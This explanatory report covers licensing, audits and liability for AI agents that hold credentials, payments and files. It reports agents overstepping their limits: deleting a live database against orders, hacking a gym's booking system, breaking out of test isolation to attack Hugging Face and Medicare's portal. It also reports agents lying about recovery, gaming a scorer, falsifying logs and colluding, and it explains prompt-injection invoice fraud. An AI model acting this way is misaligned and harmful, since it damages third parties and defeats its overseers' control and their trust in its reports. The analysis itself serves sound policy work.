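# Licensing, audits and strict operator liability for AI agents with access to passwords, payments and files

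## What is a high-privilege AI agent, and what has gone wrong?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with limited human supervision. Agents use the same kind of model as chatbots, but they can send emails, move files or place orders themselves instead of only writing text for a person to read. A high-privilege agent can use credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to a system), make payments, or read and change important files.

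Businesses and private users already run such agents, and in 2026 several agents broke into systems that nobody had asked them to enter. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed several ways to control them. A government could require a license to run a high-privilege agent, require independent audits, or make the operator pay for any harm the agent does, even if the operator was careful. All three would apply to the person or firm that runs the agent, which is often not the company that built the model.

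### How an agent pays an invoice

The core of an agent is a language model, which takes in text and produces text. It is connected to ordinary software with a list of tools, such as reading a mailbox, opening a file or calling a bank's payment service. The software sends the model a goal and the list. The model outputs a request to use one of the tools, and the software carries it out and sends the result back as more text. The model then outputs its next request. This loop may run five times or several thousand, until the model's output indicates that the job is done or something stops the loop.

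The model can access a bank account only through the surrounding software, which uses credentials that somebody chose to give it. A law can therefore deal with an agent's access separately from the model.

Suppose a furniture wholesaler runs an agent to handle its suppliers' bills, and an invoice for £4,800 arrives by email. The work might go like this:

1. The agent opens the mailbox with a stored credential and reads the invoice.
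2. It signs in to the accounting system with a second credential and looks for a matching order.
3. It opens the supplier's record, which is a file, and compares the bank details there with those on the invoice. If they differ, it may update the record.
4. It instructs the bank to pay.
5. It saves the invoice in the accounts folder and marks the bill as settled.

Suppose the model gets the account number wrong. In a chat window this is a nuisance, because a bookkeeper checks the number against the invoice and catches the mistake. At step 4 the same error can send £4,800 to a stranger. The harm depends on what the model can access, so a mediocre model with authority over the company account can lose more money than an excellent one that can only chat. It also depends on whether anyone can undo the error. A bookkeeper can restore an overwritten record from a backup, but a bank transfer is much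 harder to recover.

Access also makes the agent worth attacking. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material the agent reads, and the agent wrongly follows it as an instruction. A fraudster could add a line to the invoice telling the agent that the supplier has changed banks and that it should update the record before paying. The wholesaler's instructions and the fraudster's both reach the model as text. Developers train their models to resist these attacks, but no model separates the two with complete reliability.

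The standard defence is least privilege, a computer security rule much older than agents, under which a user or program gets only the access its task needs. The wholesaler could let the agent read only the invoice folder, and let it prepare payments but require a person to release any that exceed £500 or go to a new account. It could also replace the agent's use of the bookkeeper's password with a delegation token, a credential that records who authorised the agent, for what and until when. But each restriction hands some of the work back to a human. Operators like the wholesaler buy agents to get rid of that work, so they are always tempted to grant too much access.

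### Who stands behind the agent

The developer is the company that builds the underlying AI model. The operator is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work, sets its permissions and connects it to systems; many laws call this party the "deployer". The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Here the wholesaler is both operator and principal. If it hired a bookkeeping firm that ran the agent, the firm would be the operator and the wholesaler only the principal. The supplier is a third party. It never agreed to deal with an agent and may not know there is one, but it can still lose money or confidential information.

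In practice, a separate firm often sells the software that surrounds the model. Some operators use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, so the developer may not know that the agent exists. A developer that runs its own agents for its own purposes is developer, operator and principal at once. Several of the worst incidents so far involved developers in this position, which matters a good deal for rules aimed at operators.

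### Rules that act before harm, and rules that act after

A licence is permission that someone must get from an authority before starting an activity, and that an authority can withdraw. Under a licensing law, the wholesaler could not switch on its agent until a regulator agreed. Registration is entry on an official list, with or without a test of fitness. It can be much less demanding than licensing, since the wholesaler might only have to fill in a form. Certification is a statement by a recognised body that a product or firm meets a standard, and it could cover the agent software instead of the wholesaler.

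In an audit, someone independent of the operator checks whether controls exist and work. For example, an auditor would check whether a £500 payment limit blocks a payment of £501, and whether anyone has switched the limit off. The auditor needs records to do this, preferably a tamper-evident log, which records actions in a way that makes later changes or deletions detectable. Audits are mainly meant to prevent harm, but an annual audit will often find harm that has already happened.

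Liability applies after harm has occurred. Suppose a wholesaler's agent emails a supplier's confidential prices to a competitor. Under negligence, the wholesaler is liable only if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm, so the supplier would have to show that the wholesaler did something careless, such as giving the agent files it didn't need. Under strict liability, the supplier would still have to prove that the agent caused the loss, but the wholesaler would be liable even if it had taken reasonable care.

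Either kind of liability can also make operators more careful in advance if they expect to pay damages. This incentive is weaker for operators who are judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay what a court would award. Licensing can keep such operators out before they cause harm for which a lawsuit would recover little or nothing.

### Failures in ordinary use

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, which was false, and he recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones. This change applied the principle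 of least privilege, because the agent had needed only a database to experiment on but had been given access to the live one.

A different kind of failure came to light in early 2026 involving OpenClaw, open-source agent software that people install on their own computers and connect to their accounts. The security firm Wiz found that Moltbook, a social network for agents popular with OpenClaw users, had left its database open to outsiders. The exposed data included about 1.5 million access tokens, and anyone holding one could have posted as the agent it belonged to. The exposure resulted from the site's poor storage of credentials people had given it and did not require a mistake by any model.

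The best-documented case of harm to a stranger is a minor one. Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, reported that Andrew, an employee of an Australian AI company, asked OpenClaw, running Anthropic's model Claude, to book him into a popular gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's software and reserved classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. Bonk (2026), in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, reported that the removal moved Andrew from fourth place to third, and that the agent could not put the other customer back.

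Sharma wrote that Andrew never asked for that. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, he had asked whether the agent could move him up the list, and the agent went ahead. Both accounts can be true, because Andrew asked a question and the agent treated it as an order. A court would have to consider that difference. The story rests largely on what one user told ABC News, so the finer details deserve some caution.

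The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber-security and signals-intelligence agency, issued a notice on 11 August, the day after the ABC's report. ASD (2026) treated the episode as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically meets the objective but conflicts with the user's intent. It advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to avoid giving them broad or unrestricted access, and to have a person review and approve their actions. Human review would have helped here, but keeping the agent to low-risk tasks would not have, because booking a gym class is already a low-risk task.

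In the gym case, Anthropic was the developer, Andrew was both operator and principal, and the gym and its other customer were third parties. A rule on operators would therefore apply to Andrew, a private individual.

### Failures in developers' own tests

The largest incident began during a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The test used a set of exercises called ExploitGym, in which an agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI ran the agents with weaker safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets.

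The best numbers come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent evaluator of AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to communicate through an improvised message board. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

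These counts are approximate because there were over a thousand extremely long transcripts, and METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry and could redact non-public information, although METR stated that it had noted in the report any redaction important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The review also covered little outside a single week, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI is the main source for what happened before and after that week.

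OpenAI reported that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. They also broke into an application that a customer was hosting with another company, Modal. Between 13 and 19 July, they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

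The agents resorted to the attack after failing to solve exercises by permitted means. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board came from those 198. METR found that some were unintentionally impossible. The agents kept trying and began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. Many had already got the flag by cheating but expected the scorer to check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. An operator with no interest in hacking can create the same conditions by accident, by giving an agent a goal it cannot reach by permitted means and no accepted way to give up.

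The incident also complicates the argument that privilege matters more than ability. Nobody gave these agents access to Hugging Face, but on 10 July one of them found 14 working credentials exposed on the internet, and the agents continued from there. Least privilege limits the access an operator grants, but it does much less to limit what a capable agent can obtain for itself. A licence based only on the access the operator granted would have put these agents in too low a class.

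OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team rebuilt it, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, but the company did not learn until the next day that its agents had been attacking Hugging Face, Fortune reported.

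Hugging Face, the victim, did much of the investigation itself. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intrusion and its staff reconstructed a timeline of around 17,600 logged events. They first tried commercial models for the analysis, but safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator's from an attacker's. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight Chinese model on its own hardware. Records the agents could not reach were especially valuable here, because METR found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

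OpenAI's other well-known incident began with an ordinary research request. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), held on 24 September, Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI's research team had used an internal model on 18 June to research public spending on medicine. The agent was repeatedly blocked and looked for ways around the blocks. It got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it opened public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. Albanese said there was no evidence that the breach had affected any individual.

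His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data consisted of aggregated medical statistics, Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported. Marles also said that the system itself had "not been in any way compromised", which seems inconsistent with OpenAI's own email to Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal. According to the email, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a private account or password, had read parts of the server's program files and settings, and had created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no sign that the model had reached patient records or credentials, or deleted anything.

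The delay in reporting the breach caused more anger than the damage did. Information Age reported that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first noticed the email the following afternoon. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI said the breach happened "during internal training and evaluation". Albanese said that lessons from the breach would inform planned legislation on AI standards.

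After OpenAI's disclosures, Anthropic reviewed the logs of more than 141,000 cyber-security test runs and found that Claude had also entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to The Nightly's *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing*. This is one of the few incident reports that include the total number of runs. The figures suggest that such break-ins were rare even in tests that asked the model to hack something. They don't show how often similar incidents happen during everyday tasks, such as handling invoices or booking gym classes, and nobody has published that rate.

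In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, OpenAI was both developer and operator. It built the models, put the agents to work and set their permissions, so a law that defines an operator as whoever does the last two would cover it. A law whose duties begin only when a firm offers an agent to customers or uses one in its trade could miss both incidents while still covering the wholesaler. OpenAI has also described separate incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test while being run by other organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute. In the institute's case, the operator was a government body whose job is to find dangerous behaviour before it reaches the public, and a legislature that licensed operators would have to decide whether the institute needs a licence too.

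## What would a licence for an AI agent cover, and who has proposed one?

A law could require a licence for the agent itself, the firm that supplies it, the operator, or the human who gives it instructions. The choice determines what a regulator can check before anything goes wrong, and proposals so far differ on who or what should be licensed.

### Four things a law could license

To license an agent, a regulator would test a particular model, with its surrounding software and tools, before anyone could use it. Testers could plant instructions in emails to see whether the agent followed them, or set it an impossible task and watch for attempts to get around the rules. They could not test the agent with the access each customer would later give it. The agent also changes whenever the developer updates the model.

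A supplier's licence would go to the firm that sells or hosts the agent software. The regulator would examine how the firm stores its customers' credentials, how much access its product requests by default, and how quickly it reports a breach. These inspections are useful for preventing failures like Replit's, which came from excessive access. They are of little use when an agent has no supplier in the ordinary sense. People install OpenClaw themselves from freely available code, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers.

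An operator's licence would go to whoever sets the agent's permissions. The wholesaler with the invoice agent would have to show that it caps payments, keeps records and can pay for likely damage. This kind of licence comes closest to the source of the danger. But the wholesaler cannot inspect the model for faults, and there are far more operators than suppliers. If the law counted everyone who connects an agent to a personal email account, the regulator would have to license as many people as a driving-licence agency does.

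A user's licence would go to the person who instructs the agent, such as the wholesaler's bookkeeper, after a course and an exam. A trained bookkeeper might notice that the agent has too much access. However, agents take most of their steps with nobody watching, and they may not follow good instructions. Replit's agent ignored an order from Jason Lemkin that such a course would have taught him to give.

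The American licensing proposals of 2023 focused instead on developers and the power of their models, regardless of what those models were later connected to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", a remark quoted in *The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal for licensing users. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body for companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models.

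### The AI AGENT Act

One bill in the US Congress comes close to licensing agents. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June and invited comments. Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. OpenAI disclosed the same day that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Warner cited the attack in presenting the bill, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) is pending in the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

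The introduced bill has the same main parts as the June draft, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The finer details below, including the 180-day and 14-day periods, come from the draft, and Warner may have changed some of them in July.

The bill's main purpose is to promote competition. Large shopping sites and social networks can currently block an agent that acts for one of their customers. The bill would require them to admit such agents through a dedicated interface, on the same terms as the customer, and in return the agent's provider would have to register. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes the bill as an e-commerce consumer protection measure and as the first draft federal law "to deal with agentic AI power".

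The June version of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) covers "custodial user agents", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform in a way that is transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. A large platform is one that serves consumers, for example in shopping, social media or personal finance, and had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The provider is anyone who "operates or offers" such an agent, including a person who runs one only for himself, so the definition covers both suppliers and operators. But a local gym is much too small to count as a large platform, and most of what the wholesaler's agent does, in a mailbox and an accounting system, would probably fall outside the bill too.

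A provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, before any of its agents used a platform's interface. The FTC could let providers register by self-attestation, which means declaring for themselves that they meet the terms. The FTC or an approved outside body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration.

It is unclear whether the draft AI AGENT Act would create a licence or only a list of registered providers. The draft doesn't make a provider wait for the evaluation before its agents start work, and it sets no test that a registration must pass. On that reading, a provider could fill in a form and have agents inside people's shopping accounts the next day. Yet the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* refers to "pre-vetting", and the office's one-page summary, *AI AGENT Act*, describes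 a regime "swift enough to approve innovative user services". The FTC would have to settle in its rules whether registration takes effect only after approval, which would make the scheme a licence for providers.

The FTC could also recognise independent certification bodies, which would publish standards at least as strict as the duties in the Act and reassess providers periodically. The FTC would presume that a certified provider was complying unless evidence showed otherwise. No certifier could belong to a single provider or platform, or get most of its revenue from one. A certifier could still depend entirely on the industry it judged, for example by earning a tenth of its income from each of ten providers.

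Registered agents would come with duties to the user:

- They must keep the user's data secure and use it only for the task, which rules out selling it or using it for advertising.
- They must not benefit themselves at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.
- They must act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person.
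- They must keep real-time records and show them to the user on request, apart from any the user has told them to delete.
- They may hand their authority to another company's agent only with the user's express permission.

No contract or terms of service could waive these duties. The draft places them on the agent, which has no money and cannot appear in court, so another clause requires the provider to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply.

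The FTC could deregister a provider if the provider or its agent broke the duties. One clause seems to allow this after a single violation by an agent, while another attributes an agent's violations to the provider only when they form "a pattern or practice". The difference would matter a lot to a provider with a million agents, since some of them will make mistakes every day. The FTC could also impose fines, counting each affected user as a separate violation.

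Platforms could themselves refuse an agent whose provider had not registered, one that repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity, or one whose user had withdrawn consent. They could also set security standards, which they would have to file with the FTC for publication, and refuse agents that fell short. A platform that refused an agent for falling short would have to report the refusal to the FTC, give the provider its reasons and allow 14 days to fix the problem. It could keep the agent out until the provider showed that the agent met the standards. The provider could appeal, and the FTC could overrule a refusal that was arbitrary or unsupported. The draft puts the 14 days in square brackets, which suggests that the number was provisional.

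### What the bill leaves open

The largest gap in the bill concerns losses. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that if a user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected, the bill does not allocate the loss among the user, the hotel, the platform and the provider. It also does not settle when an agent's actions bind the user to a contract. Losses are likewise unallocated when a prompt injection tricks a properly registered agent into buying something. The user could complain to the FTC, which might fine the provider, but the draft gives an injured person no right to sue under the Act. This omission does not reflect a general reluctance to create such rights, because another bill in Warner's package lets survivors of child sexual abuse sue when their likeness appears in AI-generated material.

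The duties are also owed only to the user. If the gym in the Australian case had been a large platform, Andrew might have been able to complain that the agent went against his reasonable expectations by removing another customer from the waiting list. The other customer, who suffered the harm, could have complained only by showing that the agent had broken some duty to Andrew. The draft would set up a working group of federal agencies to develop proposals on harm that agents cause to businesses and the government through fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". Meanwhile, existing liability law would continue to apply, since the draft overrides state law only where the two conflict.

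A second gap matters more for agents that hold passwords. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address an agent that controls the user's own browser and deals with the platform "as" the user. The registration duty applies to agents that use the new interface, so an agent that signs in with the user's password might avoid it, even though its access is harder to limit and to tell apart from the user's own. Providers that wanted to avoid FTC oversight would have a reason to build that kind of agent, unless platforms found ways to block it.

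The bill would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack either, because OpenAI's agents were not acting for a user and they broke in. A companion bill, the Secure AI Development Act, comes closer. According to *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, the National Security Agency would lead mandatory testing of the most advanced models before deployment. This rule would apply to developers, and it might have come too late to prevent the attack, which happened during the developer's own tests.

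### Licences for people and for transactions

*The AI Driver's Licence*, a policy proposal written when GPT-4o was among the leading models, would license human users. Anyone wanting to use an advanced AI system would have to prove their identity, take an online course on safety and ethics, and pass an exam, a process that would take five to twelve hours. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit those organisations. AI providers would have to check that each customer held a licence, and would face penalties if they didn't.

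The proposed licence would be less demanding than its name suggests. Among the existing licences the proposal compares it with, it is much closer to a certificate for researchers who handle human data, which takes about five hours online, than to a British driving licence, which the proposal says takes three to six months and requires practical lessons. The proposal rejects background checks as too slow and costly. It also prefers a single class of licence, for simplicity, so someone who passed the exam in order to have an agent summarise documents could then put one in charge of a bank account.

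The licence's scope also suits agents poorly. It would apply to systems in the "high risk" category of the EU's AI Act, which depends largely on what a system is for, such as screening job applicants. An agent that pays suppliers' bills would probably fall outside that category. The proposal acknowledges that a careful user cannot guarantee a safe model, that people could avoid the licence by using systems from abroad, and that some occupational licences, such as those for florists, serve mainly to restrict entry and raise prices. Training might still help in offices by teaching staff not to give an agent their own passwords, but that seems more like a reason to require employers to provide it than to examine everyone who uses AI.

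In *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, the technology writer Sinead Bovell proposes licensing agents according to what they can do. Agents that fill in forms or help debug code would not need a licence. An agent that spends money, signs contracts or moves financial assets would need one from a body she nicknames BISA, because it would work like Visa. The owner would prove their identity to BISA, much as people do when they open a bank account, so that the licence could be traced to them. An airline selling a ticket to the agent would have to check that its licence was valid. BISA could revoke the licence if the owner used the agent for fraud, and shut the agent down if someone hacked it.

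A company would hold one corporate licence instead of a separate licence for each agent. If it ran 100,000 agents, it would tie those that handle high-value transactions or negotiate with outsiders to that licence.

Bovell also addresses who pays for losses, which Warner's bill does not. She would pay if her own agent booked the wrong flight, and a company would pay if its agent made a bad trade. If someone hacks an agent, responsibility depends on whose security failed. She calls faults in the underlying model "murkier". But her licence would mostly establish who is responsible for an agent, since BISA would verify the owner's identity without testing whether the agent worked well or had too much access. Her dividing line is also too narrow to cover the incidents so far. Replit's agent was a coding assistant and the agent in the Medicare portal was reading statistics, and neither needed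 to spend anything to cause trouble. Financial law already requires authorisation for some of the activities she would license.

### Australia's planned regulator

Australia is responding to the Medicare breach with a rule for companies. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that a new AI safety regulator would enforce legislated standards on all frontier AI companies (those developing the most advanced models) "that want to operate in Australia", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). AI companies would also have to report hacks, according to Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) mentions "significant penalties".

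A rapid review then made 18 recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). They include a duty to report misaligned AI behaviour (behaviour that departs from what people intended) and possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct.

None of these measures is explicitly a permit. The phrase "want to operate in Australia" could fit either a licence or a standard enforced only through penalties, so the legislation will have to make clear whether companies need approval before they operate.

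The plan suits the case that prompted it. OpenAI is a frontier company, so standards for such companies could apply to it even when it runs an agent for its own research. A reporting duty might also have shortened the twelve weeks that Services Australia waited to hear of the breach. The plan as announced would do little about Andrew's gym booking or the wholesaler's payments, because neither Andrew nor the wholesaler is a frontier company.

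### A licence with four tiers

Bovell's proposal divides agents into those that need a licence and those that don't. A finer scale could set stricter conditions for each step up in access. Nobody has enacted the scheme below, and its figures are only illustrative, but it shows what a regulator would have to decide.

| Tier | What the credentials allow | What the wholesaler's agent could do | Condition |
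|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read-only access | Reading selected files, with no way to send anything out | Match invoices to orders and flag differences | No permission needed, but the agent has its own credential and keeps a log |
| 2. Reversible changes | Edits and deletions that the operator can undo | Update order records and mark bills as settled | Online registration, plus a regular test that the backups work |
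| 3. Capped payments | Payments to approved accounts, up to a fixed limit | Pay bills of up to £500, and £2,000 a day in total | A quick licence for operators that use a certified product and can cover the largest possible loss |
| 4. Unrestricted credentials | Anything the account holder can do, including creating new credentials | Use the bookkeeper's full banking password | Individual approval, an independent audit, insurance and a named person who can stop the agent |

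The tier would have to depend on what the credential permits. If the wholesaler gives its agent the bookkeeper's full password and tells it never to pay more than £500, the agent belongs in tier 4, because only the model's compliance with that instruction prevents a larger payment. It moves down to tier 3 if the bank's software rejects payments above £500.

An agent limited to £500 per payment could still spend £240,000 in an eight-hour day by making one payment a minute, so the table adds a daily limit. If the bookkeeper checks the account every Friday, the agent can lose at most £10,000 in the five working days between checks, and the wholesaler would have to show that it had that much in cash or insurance. That condition would also deal with operators too poor to pay damages, at least for this kind of loss.

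Permissions that are safe separately can also be dangerous in combination. If an agent can both edit supplier records and pay the accounts listed in them, the fraudster's invoice trick works without breaking any limit. The list of approved accounts therefore has to be stored where the agent cannot change it. An agent that can read confidential prices and send email could disclose them, and no backup can undo that, so tier 1 does not let the agent send anything out. Someone would have to examine how the permissions work together, because these risks would not be apparent from a list.

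The scheme would have placed the agents in some incidents too low. Andrew's agent would have been in tier 2 because it had an ordinary gym login, and a member can normally cancel a booking. But it found a flaw that let it do something it could not reverse. OpenAI's test agents would have been near the bottom of the scale because they had few official permissions. A partial remedy would be to put an agent in tier 4, whatever credentials it holds, if its operator has weakened its safeguards or is testing its ability to hack. That would cover OpenAI's test, but not an everyday agent that is unexpectedly good at finding flaws.

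### Approval takes months and agents change weekly

The main objection to licensing is that reviews would be too slow. If a provider updated its agent every week and the FTC took the full 180 days allowed in Warner's draft, the FTC's findings would describe a version about 25 releases old that nobody was using. If each version had to wait for approval, customers would be using agents half a year out of date. Those agents could be less safe, because updates also fix security holes.

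Supporters of licensing can reply that the law need not license each version of an agent. Warner's draft registers the provider, so an update requires no new registration. Bovell's corporate licence is similar, and the tiered scheme licenses an operator to grant a certain level of access. A bank's £500 limit, for example, applies whichever version of the model the agent runs.

This reply is convincing for the lower tiers, where ordinary software limits the damage. It is much weaker for unrestricted credentials, because almost nothing apart from the model's own behaviour prevents a large loss, and a new version can behave differently with the same permissions. An older model might have booked Andrew's class without noticing the flaw in the gym's software. Often the operator won't know the model has changed, because the developer can update it overnight on its own servers.

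Licensing the firm doesn't fully solve this either. OpenAI has more money and expertise than almost any other operator and would probably pass a general test of fitness, but its monitoring raised no alert until days after the attack on Hugging Face began.

Self-attestation is faster only because the check comes after the agent has started work. If the FTC accepted forms at once and took 180 days to review them, a careless or dishonest provider could have almost six months of access to people's accounts. Platforms would do much of the early enforcement, since the draft lets them refuse an agent that fails their security standards without waiting for the FTC. Some platforms sell competing agents and would have a motive to be strict with rivals, which is partly why the draft includes a right of appeal.

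For tier 4, a regulator could license the operator's procedure for handling updates. The operator might have to get advance notice of model changes from the developer, run each new version on a copy of its data for a week before giving it live credentials, and keep the old version ready in case the new one caused problems. This would delay each update by about a week. Urgent security fixes would need a faster route, and operators might be tempted to use it for every update. A business that found a week too long could give up the unrestricted password and work within a payment cap.

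## When does an AI agent that moves money already need a licence?

Financial regulators already license much of what an AI agent can do with other people's money, such as sending a payment order to a bank or introducing a borrower to a lender. The rules apply to the activity, whether a clerk, a website or an AI agent carries it out, so a company that supplies an agent may already need a licence under existing law.

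No jurisdiction appears to license an agent as a financial institution. An agent has no capital or directors, and a court cannot fine it, so a company has to hold the licence. Most of these rules also apply only to firms that serve customers as a business. When the furniture wholesaler's agent pays the wholesaler's own bills, the wholesaler is not providing a payment service to anyone, so it needs no licence, however much access the agent has.

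### What the British regulator expects

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which authorises and supervises financial firms in the UK, set out its position in *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026. The document covers financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy agents in financial services. It explains when existing licences apply and creates no new ones.

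Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reported that, for licensing, the FCA distinguishes between informing a customer and acting for her. A supplier whose agent can pay bills, find loans or pick investments has to establish which of these services require approval. Providing some kinds of information is also a regulated activity. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, lists the activities that the FCA says may require authorisation, which include financial advice, financial promotions and account information services as well as payments and credit broking. An agent that recommends a particular pension could therefore need an authorised firm behind it even if it never moves money.

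A product can also start to need a licence after launch. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an app that at first only presents financial information and later gains functions that need authorisation. A supplier could therefore start providing a regulated service through a routine update. Albu reported that the FCA intends to keep assessing these products as they change.

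Calling itself a technology company doesn't exempt a supplier, according to the FCA, because Parliament has defined the regulated activities and what counts is what the agent does. The supplier's contracts do matter, though. Buckingham Capital Consulting, which advises firms on regulation, says an AI business can stay outside payment regulation if it provides technology to a regulated institution and doesn't provide the payment service itself. That is harder to argue if the business contracts directly with the customer and its agent initiates, controls or executes payments. So if two suppliers sold identical software, one to a bank and one to the public, only the second might need a licence.

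The FCA said it would use its powers against firms that offer regulated services without authorisation. Providing payment services without authorisation is a criminal offence in the UK, punishable by up to two years in prison.

### Who answers inside a bank

A bank that uses an agent already has its licence, so the FCA is concerned with who is responsible for compliance. The bank and its senior managers remain responsible whether the bank built the system or bought it. According to Albu, they have to understand how autonomous the system is, what risks it creates and which controls would work in real time and under stress.

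The UK's senior managers regime holds individual bank managers accountable. Regulators must approve a bank's most senior people before they start, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Suppose a bank's agent starts sending payments to the wrong accounts after the developer updates the model. The manager responsible for payments could not simply blame the developer. She would have to explain what the bank did to test updates and limit the damage. She would not be punished if she had taken reasonable steps, so the regime is closer to negligence than to strict liability.

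This rule is stronger than anything in Senator Warner's bill, which names no individual inside a provider. But legislators designed the regime for banks, insurers and investment firms, and it has not covered firms licensed only for payments. A start-up with only a payments licence may therefore have no manager with the same personal exposure, even if its agent has access to thousands of bank accounts.

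### Permission to see an account, and permission to pay from it

Two licences matter most for agents that work with bank accounts. One covers account information services, which gather data from accounts a customer holds with other firms, as budgeting apps do. The other covers payment initiation services, which send a payment order to the customer's bank at the customer's request. Both licences come from the EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015, which the UK put into its Payment Services Regulations 2017 and kept after leaving the EU.

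A firm that only provides account information can register, which is a lighter process than full authorisation. It needs no minimum capital, but it does need insurance or a similar guarantee against claims for unauthorised or fraudulent access to customers' data. A firm that initiates payments needs full authorisation. It must show the FCA:

- a business plan with a budget for its first three years
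- at least €50,000 of capital, plus insurance
- directors and managers of good repute who know the business
- workable procedures for security, risk and incidents

Once authorised, the firm must identify itself to the bank whenever it initiates a payment. It may not hold the customer's money as part of the service, and may not change the amount or the payee. This last rule suits agents well because the firm would break the conditions under which it operates if a prompt injection caused its agent to redirect a payment to a fraudster, whatever the agent's instructions had been.

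The two licences roughly match the first tier (read-only access) and third tier (payments) of the scheme described earlier. But an applicant doesn't have to show that its model resists prompt injection or stops when it can't complete a task, although the FCA could ask about both as part of risk control. The rules date from a time when this kind of software did what its programmers had written, and they focus on the firm's honesty and solvency.

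### Consent when the customer is asleep

Under the UK regulations, a customer can consent to a single payment or to a series of payments. When she looks at her account online or makes an electronic payment, her bank must carry out strong customer authentication, which means checking at least two of three things: something she knows (a password), something she has (her phone) and something she is (a fingerprint). For an online payment, the check must produce a code tied to the amount and payee, so that a thief who intercepts it cannot use it to pay someone else.

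The procedure is designed for a person who is present and knows what she is about to buy. If she tells an agent on Monday to find cheap printer ink, and it finds some at 3 a.m. on Wednesday, the amount and payee that go in the code were not yet known on Monday. The agent can wake her or wait. It could also use her password and intercept the codes sent to her phone to complete the payment, but that would defeat the purpose of the check.

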